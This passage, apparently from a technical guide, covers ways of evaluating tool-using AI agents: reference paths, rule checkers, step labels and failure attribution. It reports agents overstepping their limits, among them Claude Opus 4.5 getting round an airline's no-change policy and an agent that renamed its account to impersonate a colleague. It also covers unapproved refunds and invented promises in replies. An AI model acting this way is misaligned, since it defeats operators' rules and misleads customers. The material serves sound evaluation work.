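Writing reference paths for a large benchmark is slow. For *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual order by building the paths first and then generating user requests to fit them. They took 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, a catalogue of online services, in ten domains such as travel, finance and music. They ran each tool, discarded those that returned errors and rewrote unclear descriptions. They also removed tools that duplicated others, so that each task would have a definite answer.

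The benchmark has two kinds of path. For parallel paths, a language model received a type of task and a list of tools, and proposed a set of independent calls, usually three to a little over ten. For sequential paths, the researchers first drew a graph of the tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's output could supply an argument for the second. They then wrote chains of tools by hand, for example from a city to its hotels to the details of one hotel, and a language model filled in the particulars. Each parallel path has a simple request, which states what is needed, and a hard one, which only implies it. For example, a simple request might ask for hotels sorted by review score, while the hard one asks for hotels "with good record". The benchmark has 5,670 requests, which the researchers checked by program and by hand.

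The exact-match measure in TRAJECT-Bench compares only tool names. Inclusion is recall, the share of reference tools that the model called. A third measure compares the arguments, and a judge decides whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer. The table gives results on parallel requests for four of the ten models tested, all from 2025.

| | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Correct answer, hard |
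|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 49.8% |
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 66.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% | 13.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |

Indirect wording roughly halved the best models' exact-match rates and reduced the other models' rates far more. Claude 3.7 called more than half of the reference tools on average, but it called exactly the reference set in fewer than one in seven hard requests.

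He and colleagues sorted the failures into several types. Models confused similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music, or chose a tool without considering what arguments it needed. They misinterpreted users' requests. They also made redundant calls, such as fetching the codes of every airport in the world to answer a question about Zurich. That last error resembles Run A, and exact match penalises it as heavily as calling entirely the wrong tools.

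Scores also fell as the reference path grew longer, most steeply between three and five tools, which He and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck. Part of the fall comes from the metric itself. If a model had a 90% chance of choosing each tool correctly, and the choices were independent, it would match a three-tool path 73% of the time, a five-tool path 59% and a seven-tool path 48%. Its score would fall most steeply at first, even though it was equally good at every choice.

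The reference paths helped locate a fault outside the model. In one experiment, a separate search component selected 20 tools for the model to choose from. On hard requests, it found only about 58% of the reference tools, and Claude 4's exact-match rate fell from 44.5% to about 3%. Comparison with the reference showed that the model had never been offered many of the tools it needed, whereas a score for the final answer would have shown only that something had gone wrong.

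### Right answers by other routes

GPT-5 mini answered 38.0% of the hard requests correctly but matched the reference tools in only 15.5%. So it got the right answer with a different set of tools in at least 22.5% of the requests, or 59% of its correct answers. These could be valid solutions that the reference path doesn't cover, which would make exact match unfair. But He and colleagues note that a model can also answer from memory after calling the wrong tools, and the judge of the final answers may have been lenient.

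A judge also rated how far each set of calls could solve the request, and GPT-5 mini's average fell from 8.2 on simple requests to 1.7 on hard ones. If the judge was reliable, most of the sets that didn't match the reference were poor, rather than workable alternatives.

Path scores and answer accuracy can move in opposite directions. When Claude 4 used the same tools in a ReAct loop, seeing each result before making its next call, its exact-match rate on hard requests rose from 44.5% to 46.3%, but its rate of correct answers fell from 51.7% to 41.8%. He and colleagues conclude that ReAct consistently improves tool use, which is true of exact match but not of correct answers.

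Apart from the ReAct experiments, TRAJECT-Bench mostly tests planning. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that the model receives all the tool descriptions and predicts its calls in one go. That paper adapts the benchmark to live agents, which have to search for their tools and may try several calls before they make the right one. Exact match against a reference path that lists only the correct calls would penalise an agent for its failed attempts, even if it recovered from them.

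### The objection that paths are too rigid

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. It found this approach "too rigid" because agents often find valid solutions that test designers did not anticipate. It usually prefers to grade what the agent produced.

Even at the simple refund desk, requiring a fixed sequence rules out correct runs. The agent must look up the order before checking eligibility or reading the policy, which requires the product code from that lookup. It must finish all its checks before paying, and pay before replying. If looking up an order does not count as acting on it, the agent can identify Ana at any point before the payment. The same six calls can therefore be made in eight acceptable sequences, but exact match accepts only one. Coding tasks allow much more variety, and some of Sahoo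 and colleagues' "lucky passes" were valid solutions that differed from the reference path.

Anthropic's best-known example comes from τ²-bench. A customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to change flights, which the airline's policy forbids. Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around the rule and failed the task, although Anthropic's guide calls its solution better for the user. The system card, a report Anthropic published with the model, describes two such workarounds. In the first, the agent cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In the second, it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and changed the flight. It could then downgrade the customer again.

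This is good evidence that test designers fail to foresee what agents will do, but not much evidence about path matching. Opus 4.5 failed because the benchmark expected a different outcome, a refusal, not because it made its calls in an unexpected order. The benchmark already graded what the agent produced, so grading that way would not have prevented the failure.

Whether the solution was better is also debatable. The customer got the flight, but Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that the policy was meant to prevent this, and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to forbid changing a flight by any means. An airline might reasonably regard the original run as a failure and its own policy as badly written.

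Such disputes can affect scores. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the tasks, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also dealt with other faults, so the loopholes account for only part of the change.

Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) give similar advice in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tools and suggest a looser check, for example by a judge, of whether the agent solved the problem safely. When a task is simple and has one best solution, they recommend a strict check, such as testing that a coding agent ran the test suite.

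### Looser references

Evaluators can answer the objection by accepting more than one reference path. An evaluation tool from Maxim lets a developer list alternatives, exactly one of which the run must match, and mark groups of calls that may come in any order. The developer still has to think of the alternatives in advance, which Anthropic says designers don't do.

A partial order removes some of that work. The evaluator lists the six calls for Ana's request and states only which must come before which, instead of listing all eight sequences. If extra calls are allowed, Runs A and C pass and Runs B and D fail, which none of the standard metrics achieved. However, an agent that handled Ana's refund perfectly and then refunded someone else's order would also pass. Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator* supports ordered and unordered steps together with a list of disallowed tools, but banning a whole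 tool can't help here because the task requires one payment. The evaluator would have to limit the number of payments or check the database.

Many tests need even less. In an example from Mullen and Gunderman, a user asks for the weather in Mountain View, and the test checks only that the agent searched the web instead of answering from memory. Google Cloud's single tool use metric does this kind of check, ignoring order and repetition. Anthropic's sample test for a refund task requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund and send a confirmation, but doesn't specify their order. It also allows any refund up to $100, where a reference path would normally give an exact amount.

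Comparing the full sequence is still useful for detecting change. ADK recommends path matching for regression tests, which check that an update hasn't altered behaviour on established cases. If an agent took six steps last week and takes seven on the same case today, the exact-match failure gives developers a reason to look at the trace, though the new path may still be correct. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* also recommends strict matching where an agent must look up a policy before authorising an action. Strict matching is excessive for that purpose, because it requires every other call to match as well.

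At the refund desk, the most important requirement is that the agent calls `check_eligibility` and gets approval for the payment before it calls `issue_refund`. This applies in all six scenarios, so an evaluator can write it as a single rule that leaves the rest of the path open, and check it without a reference path.

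## Checking rules along the trace

A rule checker is a program that reads a trace in order and tests whether each call was allowed, given what had happened before it. Mohammadi wrote such a checker for the refund desk. It keeps a pool of known values, which starts with the customer's email address and the order number from the request. After each call, the checker adds the values in the observation to the pool only if the call succeeded.

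Three of its rules are:

- Grounding: every email address, order number, product code or amount that the agent passes to a tool must already be in the pool.
- Approval: before the agent calls `issue_refund`, an earlier `check_eligibility` on the same order must have found it eligible.
- Amount: the refund must equal the authorised amount to within a cent.

The table applies them to Run D, in which the agent pays Ana EUR 108.00 and checks eligibility afterwards.

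| Step | Call | Rules | Added to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `get_customer(Ana's email)` | no violation | Ana's record |
| 1 | `lookup_order(1042)` | no violation | KETTLE-07; 120.00 |
| 2 | `get_policy(KETTLE-07)` | no violation | 30 days; 10% |
| 3 | `issue_refund(1042, 108.00)` | breaks grounding and approval; no authorised amount to compare | confirmation |
| 4 | `check_eligibility(1042)` | no violation | not eligible: already refunded |
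| 5 | `reply(text)` | no violation | nothing |

The missing approval is the serious fault. The grounding rule also fires, because the agent calculated 108.00 from the price and the fee, and that figure had not appeared in any observation. The arithmetic was right, but the written procedure allows only values from the request or an observation. If the agent had paid the full EUR 120.00, the grounding rule would not have fired, because that amount came from the order lookup. The amount rule would still have had nothing to compare it with, so only the approval rule would have caught the fault.

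One mistake can therefore break several rules. Mohammadi's checker reports only the earliest violation, and uses a fixed priority order to choose between violations at the same step.

### Writing rules precisely

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as the dominant language for specifying what agents must and must not do. In this notation the approval rule is

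for every order *x*: ¬refund(*x*) W approved(*x*)

where ¬ means "not" and W means "until, if ever". No refund on an order may occur before its approval, and if the approval never comes, neither may the refund. A run that ends in escalation satisfies the rule.

When an agent makes calls in parallel, an eligibility check in the same batch as the refund doesn't count as approval, even if it comes first in the list. So the checker has to treat an approval as available only from the next step.

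*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains that rules differ in how much of the trace a checker needs. To check a cap on refunds, it needs only the current call, while for the approval rule it also needs the earlier calls. If approvals expired after an hour, it would need timestamps too. A rule against misleading the customer depends on the meaning of free text, which this kind of checking doesn't cover.

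The approval rule can also run live and block a payment before it happens. Other rules, such as "every case must eventually get a reply", can only fail once the run is over. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested two kinds of live enforcement on seven open-weight models. Blocking a call with a warning, but letting the agent repeat it, improved compliance for five of the seven. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four models, because the agents lost the chance to recover.

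### What eight rules caught

Mohammadi's checker has five more rules. The agent must look up an order before checking its eligibility. It may refund an order only if the order belongs to the customer it identified and has not been refunded already. It must reply exactly once, as its last step, and it must either refund or escalate at some point.

To measure what the eight rules catch, Mohammadi planted six types of fault in correct runs, 50 of each.

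| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy (wrong tool) | 0 of 50 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 50 of 50 |
| Refunds without an eligibility check | 50 of 50 |
| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | 50 of 50 |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | 50 of 50 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0 of 50 |

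The two zeros occur because the second order lookup uses a known order number and succeeds, and because none of the eight rules requires the agent to read the policy, although the written procedure does. No rule checks the text of the reply.

The checker raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But all the runs followed the same six-step script, which satisfies every rule by construction, so they did not test how the checker handles correct runs that depart from the script.

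Mohammadi next added a ninth rule that required the script's calls in the script's order. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults, again with no false alarms on the scripted runs. He then applied it to runs in which a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, handled the requests. Of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed, the new rule flagged 27. In 25 of these the agent had escalated more than once, in 17 it had escalated without an eligibility check, and in two it had looked up the customer twice (these groups overlap).

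Few of these departures look serious. The procedure requires an eligibility check before money moves, and an agent that escalates moves no money. A looser version of the rule, which allowed extra calls, still flagged the 17 runs without a check. The ninth rule amounted to a reference path, and it failed for the same reason path matching does.

A narrower rule, requiring a policy lookup before the agent refunds or escalates, would do better. It would catch all 50 faults, because the wrong-tool fault removes the run's only policy lookup. It would also pass at least 30 of the 47 model-driven runs, since those 30 satisfied the looser version, which includes the lookup. In general, a rule covers only the mistakes its author had in mind, and an author who widens it by copying a correct run also forbids harmless variation. A rule can have either problem and still get perfect results on scripted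 runs, so a new rule needs testing on varied runs that people have judged acceptable.

### Combining the rules into a score

Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and compute

compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

They tested the seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, using integer-arithmetic tools with names like `tool_a`. Every model did worst on the order of its calls, passing between 11% and 69% of the checks on overall sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of these checks. A program derived the checks from one correct run per task, so some failures may be harmless reorderings, as with the ninth rule. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the failures to models that skipped steps or made calls in parallel that should have been made in sequence.

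DeepSeek's overall compliance was still 0.74, because it did well on the other rules. An average can hide a serious failure. If the refund desk's eight rules had equal weights, an agent that broke only the approval rule would score 0.875, the same as an agent whose only violation was sending its reply twice.

AgentPex, the tool from Sharma and colleagues, limits this effect by capping the total at the lowest score in any critical group of rules. The cap helps only if the right rules are critical. AgentPex treats rules about the style and content of replies as critical, but puts rules about order, including checking identities before changing accounts, in a lower group. In one airline run, four remarks that were too polite or subjective capped the total at 85 out of 100. Of the three models tested, only o4-mini changed accounts without checking identities, yet it had the highest average total.

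### What the agent was allowed to know

Rules can also restrict what information an agent may use. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, checks whether the evidence behind an answer was available to a particular person at a particular time. The software records a run and drafts a "contract" from it, which lists the sources the agent must check, who may read them and what time limits apply. A person then corrects the draft. The contract sets limits on the evidence but doesn't prescribe a path. GroundEval asks three types of question:

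- Perspective: could a certain employee have known a fact on a certain date? Later documents don't count, and nor do systems closed to that employee's role.
- Counterfactual: would one event have happened without another? The two must share an identifier, such as a ticket number. Closeness in time is not enough.
- Silence: is it true that something did not happen? The agent must search the places where a record would be before it answers no.

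At the refund desk, a Silence rule would require the agent to look up order 1042 before telling Ana that nobody has refunded it.

Each run gets an answer score and a trajectory score, which measures whether the agent gathered valid evidence. The combined score is

*S* = (*w*ₐ × answer + *w*ₜ × trajectory) × (1 − *v*)²

where *v* is the rate at which tool calls broke the access or time limits. If half did, the score falls to a quarter. The trajectory has a weight of 0.7 for Silence, 0.6 for Perspective and 0.5 for Counterfactual, and the answer has the rest.

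Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people, nine software systems and 22,530 recorded events.

| | Answer score without tools | Answer score with tools | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Silence | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

In one Silence question, the agent said a colleague had not created a certain page, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. GroundEval gave the run 0.19, while two language-model judges gave the reply 0.90 and 0.85.

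Flynt overstates the result by presenting this as a failure that judges and answer scoring cannot detect. The judges saw only the question and the reply, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do with the trace. The answer was also wrong, and GroundEval's own answer score was zero. The same is true, or nearly true, of the other two cases that Flynt describes in detail. None of the three shows the failure that GroundEval is mainly meant to expose, a correct answer based on evidence the agent should not have used.

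The expected answers are also open to dispute. One question asked whether an HR employee could have known about a discussion between two colleagues. The agent said yes, because she had attended a meeting with both of them. The contract's expected answer was no, because her role had no access to meeting transcripts, and GroundEval counted seven violations against the agent for opening them. The agent had no permission to use the transcripts, but people also learn things by attending meetings. A deterministic score is repeatable, but its validity depends on the chosen definitions.

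### Process tests and recorded traces

Developers can put trace rules in the test suites they already use for ordinary software. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) has one coding agent turn a written specification into tests and another edit the customer-facing agent's prompt until the tests pass. Process tests check whether the agent used required tools, avoided forbidden ones, made calls in the right order and asked for confirmation. Outcome tests check the response, for instance whether its figures come from the data.

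The agent must end each turn by calling a `respond` tool with separate fields for its decision, its evidence and its message to the user, so that a program can read "refuse" from the decision field instead of inferring it from prose. The test data also contains made-up personal details, such as a unique social security number. If any of these details appears in a reply, the agent has leaked private data.

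Rehan also checks whether the tests can detect faults. A third coding agent rewrites the finished prompt to introduce a fault, such as permission to skip authorisation, and confirms that the behaviour has changed. The developer then checks whether at least one test fails. Across four example agents, the tests for the first version of each specification caught 96% of the faulty prompts on average. In an agent for on-call engineers, a fault that made it skip the runbook (the written instructions for handling incidents) went undetected in both successful trials, which showed that a test was missing.

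The 96% may be too high. A single failed test counts as detection, and Rehan did not rerun the tests to see how often they failed by chance. The average also leaves out trials in which the prompt never passed all its tests. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the prompts, the tests and the faults.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at BMW and Amazon Web Services. The agents record traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, and ordinary test code then checks the recorded calls. In one test, a driver gives a new phone number, and the code checks that the agent fetched the customer's data and called the update tool with that number. It doesn't check the order of the calls, so an agent that updated the record first would also pass. Developers can run the test in another language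 by translating only the driver's message, since the expected tool calls stay the same.

Some situations arise only after several turns, and a real model may not reach them reliably. Kohl and colleagues replace the model with scripted responses for the early turns, then switch to the real one for the turn they want to test. They report that this made tests faster and faults easier to trace, but acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. Nobody on the project compared development with and without such tests.

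### How many runs to check

An agent may follow a rule in one run and break it in the next, so Bhardwaj bases the verdict on repeated runs. The evaluator sets a threshold θ for the success rate, runs the agent *n* times and calculates a 95% confidence interval around the observed rate *p̂*. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above θ and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

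The table uses a threshold of 85% and an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs.

| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |

With the type of interval that Bhardwaj uses, the Wilson interval, the number of runs needed for a pass is

*n* ≥ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / (*p̂* − θ)²

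which gives 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196. If the agent had succeeded in 95% of its runs, about 49 would have been enough, because doubling the distance from the threshold divides the number by four. The evaluator does not know the observed rate in advance, however. An agent whose true rate is 90% will score below 90% about half the time, and 196 runs would then be too few.

An 85% threshold is too low for the approval rule, since few retailers would accept unapproved payments in 15% of cases. For high-risk rules such as identity checks, Rehan recommends 50 runs with no failures, although he did not try this in his experiments. But an agent that skips the check 2% of the time would still have a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of passing. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure.

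Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments it needed about 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents passed every run, and he planted no faults that would have lowered their success rate, so the experiments don't show how well the method detects a real decline. A rule checker can also get evidence from recorded traces of live use, without running the agent again.

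### Unwritten rules and free text

Elkoussy and Perez could generate their rules automatically because they had a correct run for every task, but they expect experts will have to write the rules for agents in real use. AgentPex avoids much of the work of writing rules by extracting them from the agent's instructions. When Sharma and colleagues checked ten extracted rules by hand, nine were accurate and one lacked a condition. A missing condition can cause the checker to flag permitted behaviour as a violation. AgentPex extracts only what the instructions state, so it misses rules that a company's staff all know but never wrote down.

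Free text is even harder to check. Elkoussy and Perez tried a rule that every file path, identifier and number in an agent's final answer must have appeared in a tool's output. A refusal usually contains none of these, so it passes automatically. When they told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers passed, but for the larger models most of the additional passes were refusals.

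At the refund desk, this rule would catch a reply to Ana that gives the fee as 15%, because no observation contains that number. It would miss one of Mohammadi's invented promises, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", because it contains no number or identifier to look up. Another of his replies promises a EUR 10 voucher. If the policy tool returns Ana's restocking fee as the number 10, the rule would accept the voucher too, because 10 is already in the pool. Rehan's `respond` tool would not prevent either promise. The decision field could correctly record a refund while the message, the only part Ana reads, contained a false promise.

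## Scoring each step and finding the first error

A program can detect a payment that came before its approval, but not a misread policy or an invented promise in a reply. To find such faults, evaluators have a person or a judge read the trace and mark each step right or wrong. The marks also show where a run went wrong, which a single score for the whole run does not.

### What makes a step correct

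A step is correct if, given what the agent knew at the time, its reasoning was sound, it passed the right arguments, and its instructions allowed the call. Correctness is different from usefulness (whether the step brought the task closer to completion) and efficiency (whether the run needed the step). Recovery is what the agent does after an error or a failed call, so it involves at least two steps.

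The table shows another attempt at Ana's request, Run E, in which the agent makes one harmless mistake and one expensive one.

| Step | What the agent did | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Found Ana's record | yes |
| 1 | Looked up order 1024 instead of 1042; no such order | no |
| 2 | Noticed the slip and looked up order 1042 | yes |
| 3 | Read the policy | yes |
| 4 | Checked eligibility; authorised amount EUR 108.00 | yes |
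| 5 | Refunded EUR 120.00 | no |
| 6 | Told Ana that it had refunded EUR 120.00 | debatable |

Step 1 is still wrong even though the agent then corrected it. In another run, order 1024 might exist and belong to someone else. The agent gets credit for the correction at step 2.

A sensible step can also return nothing. If Ana had written from a new email address, the customer lookup would have returned no record. The call would still have been correct, because the agent could not have known the lookup would fail, but it would not have been useful.

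Missing steps are harder to mark. Run B skipped the eligibility check, so its trace has no entry for the check, and the evaluator has to attach the error to the payment, the step that depended on it. The error's location is then partly a matter of convention. In *VERSE* (2026), a model read traces that each contained one fault planted by researchers. The model named the message just after the fault in all 169 traces with a premature finish and in 75 of the 90 with a deleted edit. Exact scoring counted all of these answers as misses.

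Step 6 of Run E is debatable. The reply correctly states that the agent refunded EUR 120.00, but it presents a wrong payment as a finished job. Whether this counts as a second error depends on the labelling rules.

### From mathematics to agents

Step-level scoring comes from research on training models to solve mathematics problems. Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, and process supervision gives it feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that the two led to similar rates of wrong answers on primary-school problems. However, to get sound reasoning behind the right answers, they needed feedback on steps or a model trained to imitate such feedback. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision worked clearly better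 on harder competition problems. They released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model learns to score steps from such labels.

The idea is harder to apply to agents. A model that writes a wrong line of algebra can try again without having done any damage, but in Run E, the money has left the retailer's account by the end of step 5. A reader can also check a line of algebra from the lines above it, whereas the correctness of an agent's step may depend on a tool's output, the company's policy or what the customer meant. Agents also often have to explore, and a search that returns no results is not a mistake in the way an arithmetic error is.

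### Labelling every step

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, measured how well language models label agents' steps. They collected 1,000 traces by running five models on 200 tasks. The tasks came from HotpotQA, τ²-bench, GAIA (questions that require web research) and BFCL (a test of calling functions over several turns). People labelled all 8,509 steps by the agents:

- +1: correct, and advances the task
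- 0: reasonable, but with little or no effect on progress
- −1: wrong or harmful

These labels combine correctness with usefulness. The instructions require judging each step only by the information available at that point. They also exempt some formatting issues, including writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. That behavior accounted for most of the violations AgentPex found in Claude's runs.

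An error-propagation rule settles cases like step 6 of Run E. After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Run E would therefore get +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1.

Two experts labelled each trace independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts could see labels suggested by three models, which may have raised their agreement. When a separate group relabelled 100 traces without the suggestions, they agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps, so the suggestions probably had a small effect at most. Agreement would be lower than 89% on hard cases alone, because many steps in a trace are plainly fine.

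Fan and colleagues scored 20 models as judges on two measures:

step accuracy = (steps on which the judge's label matches the human label) / (all steps)

first-error accuracy = (traces in which the judge and the annotators put the first −1 on the same step) / (all traces)

A trace also counts as a match on the second measure if neither the judge nor the annotators marked any step wrong.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
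|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking (2507 version) | 68.5% | 52.0% |

The gap comes partly from the propagation rule. Suppose an agent misreads the policy at step 2 of a six-step run and never recovers, so that step and every later one get −1. A judge that assigns −1 only from step 3 onward gets five of the six labels right, or 83%, but misses the first error.

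On the longest quarter of traces in each dataset, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22. The two judges that the researchers examined in detail also marked too many steps +1 and often confused neutral steps with good ones. It may not be clear whether a search was worthwhile until several steps later, when the agent either uses the results or doesn't.

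Step labels can help choose between several attempts at a task. On GAIA, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, selecting one of eight runs by predicted outcome gave a correct answer 56.6% of the time, and using step labels as well raised this to 64.2%. But all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 questions, and the gain would then be only four questions.

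The share of correct steps is a poor measure of an agent. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and had less time to make mistakes. A score that penalises errors can reward doing very little, as with the empty-response agent on τ-bench.

### Scoring steps against accumulated evidence

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) scores correctness, efficiency and recovery separately. Its method, TRACE, uses an "evidence bank" instead of a reference path. The bank records the tool, input and output of every call so far, but not the agent's thoughts. A judge uses the bank in three ways.

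1. Before each new call, the judge decides whether the evidence gathered so far supports the agent's thought. If not, the step counts as a hallucination, even if the agent was relying on true background knowledge.
2. After a tool fails, the judge decides whether the agent acknowledged the failure and tried a sensible alternative. The share of failures handled in this way is the adaptivity score.
3. After a correct final answer, the judge picks out the smallest set of evidence that is enough to support it. Efficiency is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole bank.

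If an agent gathered five pieces of evidence and needed four, its efficiency is 0.8. This measure avoids penalising an agent for taking an unusual route, but it works better for questions than for transactions. For example, Ana's closing message depends on the policy and the payment, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the customer lookup and the eligibility check were unnecessary. An agent that followed the procedure would then get a lower score.

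To test the method, Kim and colleagues planted unnecessary steps and unsupported thoughts in correct runs, and added cases in which a tool was unavailable. Compared with giving a judge the whole trace, the evidence bank raised accuracy on unnecessary steps from 86% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 56% to 70% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The gains for hallucinations were smaller, between 0 and 7 points. Unnecessary steps that agents take on their own may be less obvious than the planted ones.

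They then had nine models work as agents on GTA, a set of tasks that involve images and several tools. Some of the tools were fakes that had names like those of real ones and always returned an error. Four models judged each run, and the table gives the averages.

| Agent | Accuracy | Efficiency | Steps without hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
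| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | not scored | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The top three agents had almost the same accuracy, but o3-mini recovered from failed tools less often than the other two. Qwen-7B and Llama-3.3-70B were also close in accuracy, but Llama gathered much more unnecessary evidence. These differences would matter when choosing a model for an environment with unreliable tools or expensive calls.

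Some of the other contrasts are weaker. Kim and colleagues describe Qwen-72B as more efficient than GPT-4.1, but the gap is one point, and the four judges' scores for GPT-4.1 alone differ by seven. The adaptivity score for o3-mini appears to be based on only about 22 tool failures. Mistral-7B's nearly perfect record on hallucination is another case of an agent making few errors because it stopped early.

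### Naming the kind of error

A step label shows that something is wrong but not what to fix. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, sorted agents' errors into three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | inventing a tool's output; misreading a result; choosing the wrong tool; ignoring an instruction; wrong format |
| Planning and coordination | losing earlier context; repeating calls needlessly; drifting from the goal; dividing work badly between agents |
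| System execution | inaccurate tool description; missing access key; rate limit; service error; timeout |

The third group consists mostly of faults outside the language model, so the classification helps direct a failure to the right engineer.

Four annotators with software debugging experience found 841 errors in 148 traces from GAIA and SWE-bench, or between five and six per trace. Formatting errors and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors. In one example, an agent printed the first 20 characters of a list of files instead of the first 20 entries. This mix of errors may not be typical, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. System errors were rare, but the researchers warn that such errors can be catastrophic because an agent often cannot recover from them.

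The researchers then asked models to find and classify the errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located 55% of the errors in the GAIA traces but got both the location and the category right for only 18%. On the SWE-bench traces, the figures were 24% and 5%. Scores fell as traces grew longer, and the SWE-bench traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens (units of text, each roughly a short word). The models tested date from early 2025, and some could not accept a whole trace as input. Newer models accept longer inputs, so these results are a poor guide to what judges can do now.

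### Which step caused the failure

A developer who has a list of five or six errors must still work out which one caused the run to fail. Finding the step that caused a failure is called failure attribution. Much of the research concerns systems in which several agents share a task, where the developer also wants to know which agent was at fault.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by a counterfactual. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and let the later steps follow from the change. If τ′ is the new run, the mistake at *t* is decisive when

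*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

In other words, correcting that step would have saved the run. If this is true of several steps, the earliest one counts.

In Run E, the first error is the mistyped order number at step 1. Correcting it would have saved one lookup, but the agent would still have overpaid. The decisive error is the payment at step 5. Correcting the reply at step 6 would not have recovered the money. A method that looks for the first error would therefore send a developer to step 1 instead of step 5. Mohammadi's rule checker, which reports only the earliest violation, would also report step 1, because the number 1024 came from neither the request nor an observation.

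This reading depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means every later mistake disappears too, correcting step 1 would also have made Run E succeed, and the distinction is lost. The definition is useful only if the agent can still make the same later mistakes after the correction.

It also assumes that one correction is enough. If an agent overpays Ana and then refunds a stranger's order, correcting either payment alone leaves the run a failure, so neither error is decisive. *SIRCA* (2026) allows a set of steps to be the cause of a failure, and needs an extra stage to reduce the set to one step for benchmarks that require a single answer.

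Whether an error counts as decisive can also depend on which correction the evaluator imagines in its place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent first renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If it had searched the staff directory instead of renaming the account, it would probably have written to the right person, but if it had only left the name alone, it might still have written to the wrong one. The renaming was a serious error in either case, because the agent had no authority to do it and never reversed it. An evaluator concerned with safety should record it even if it was not decisive.

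### How well models find the decisive step

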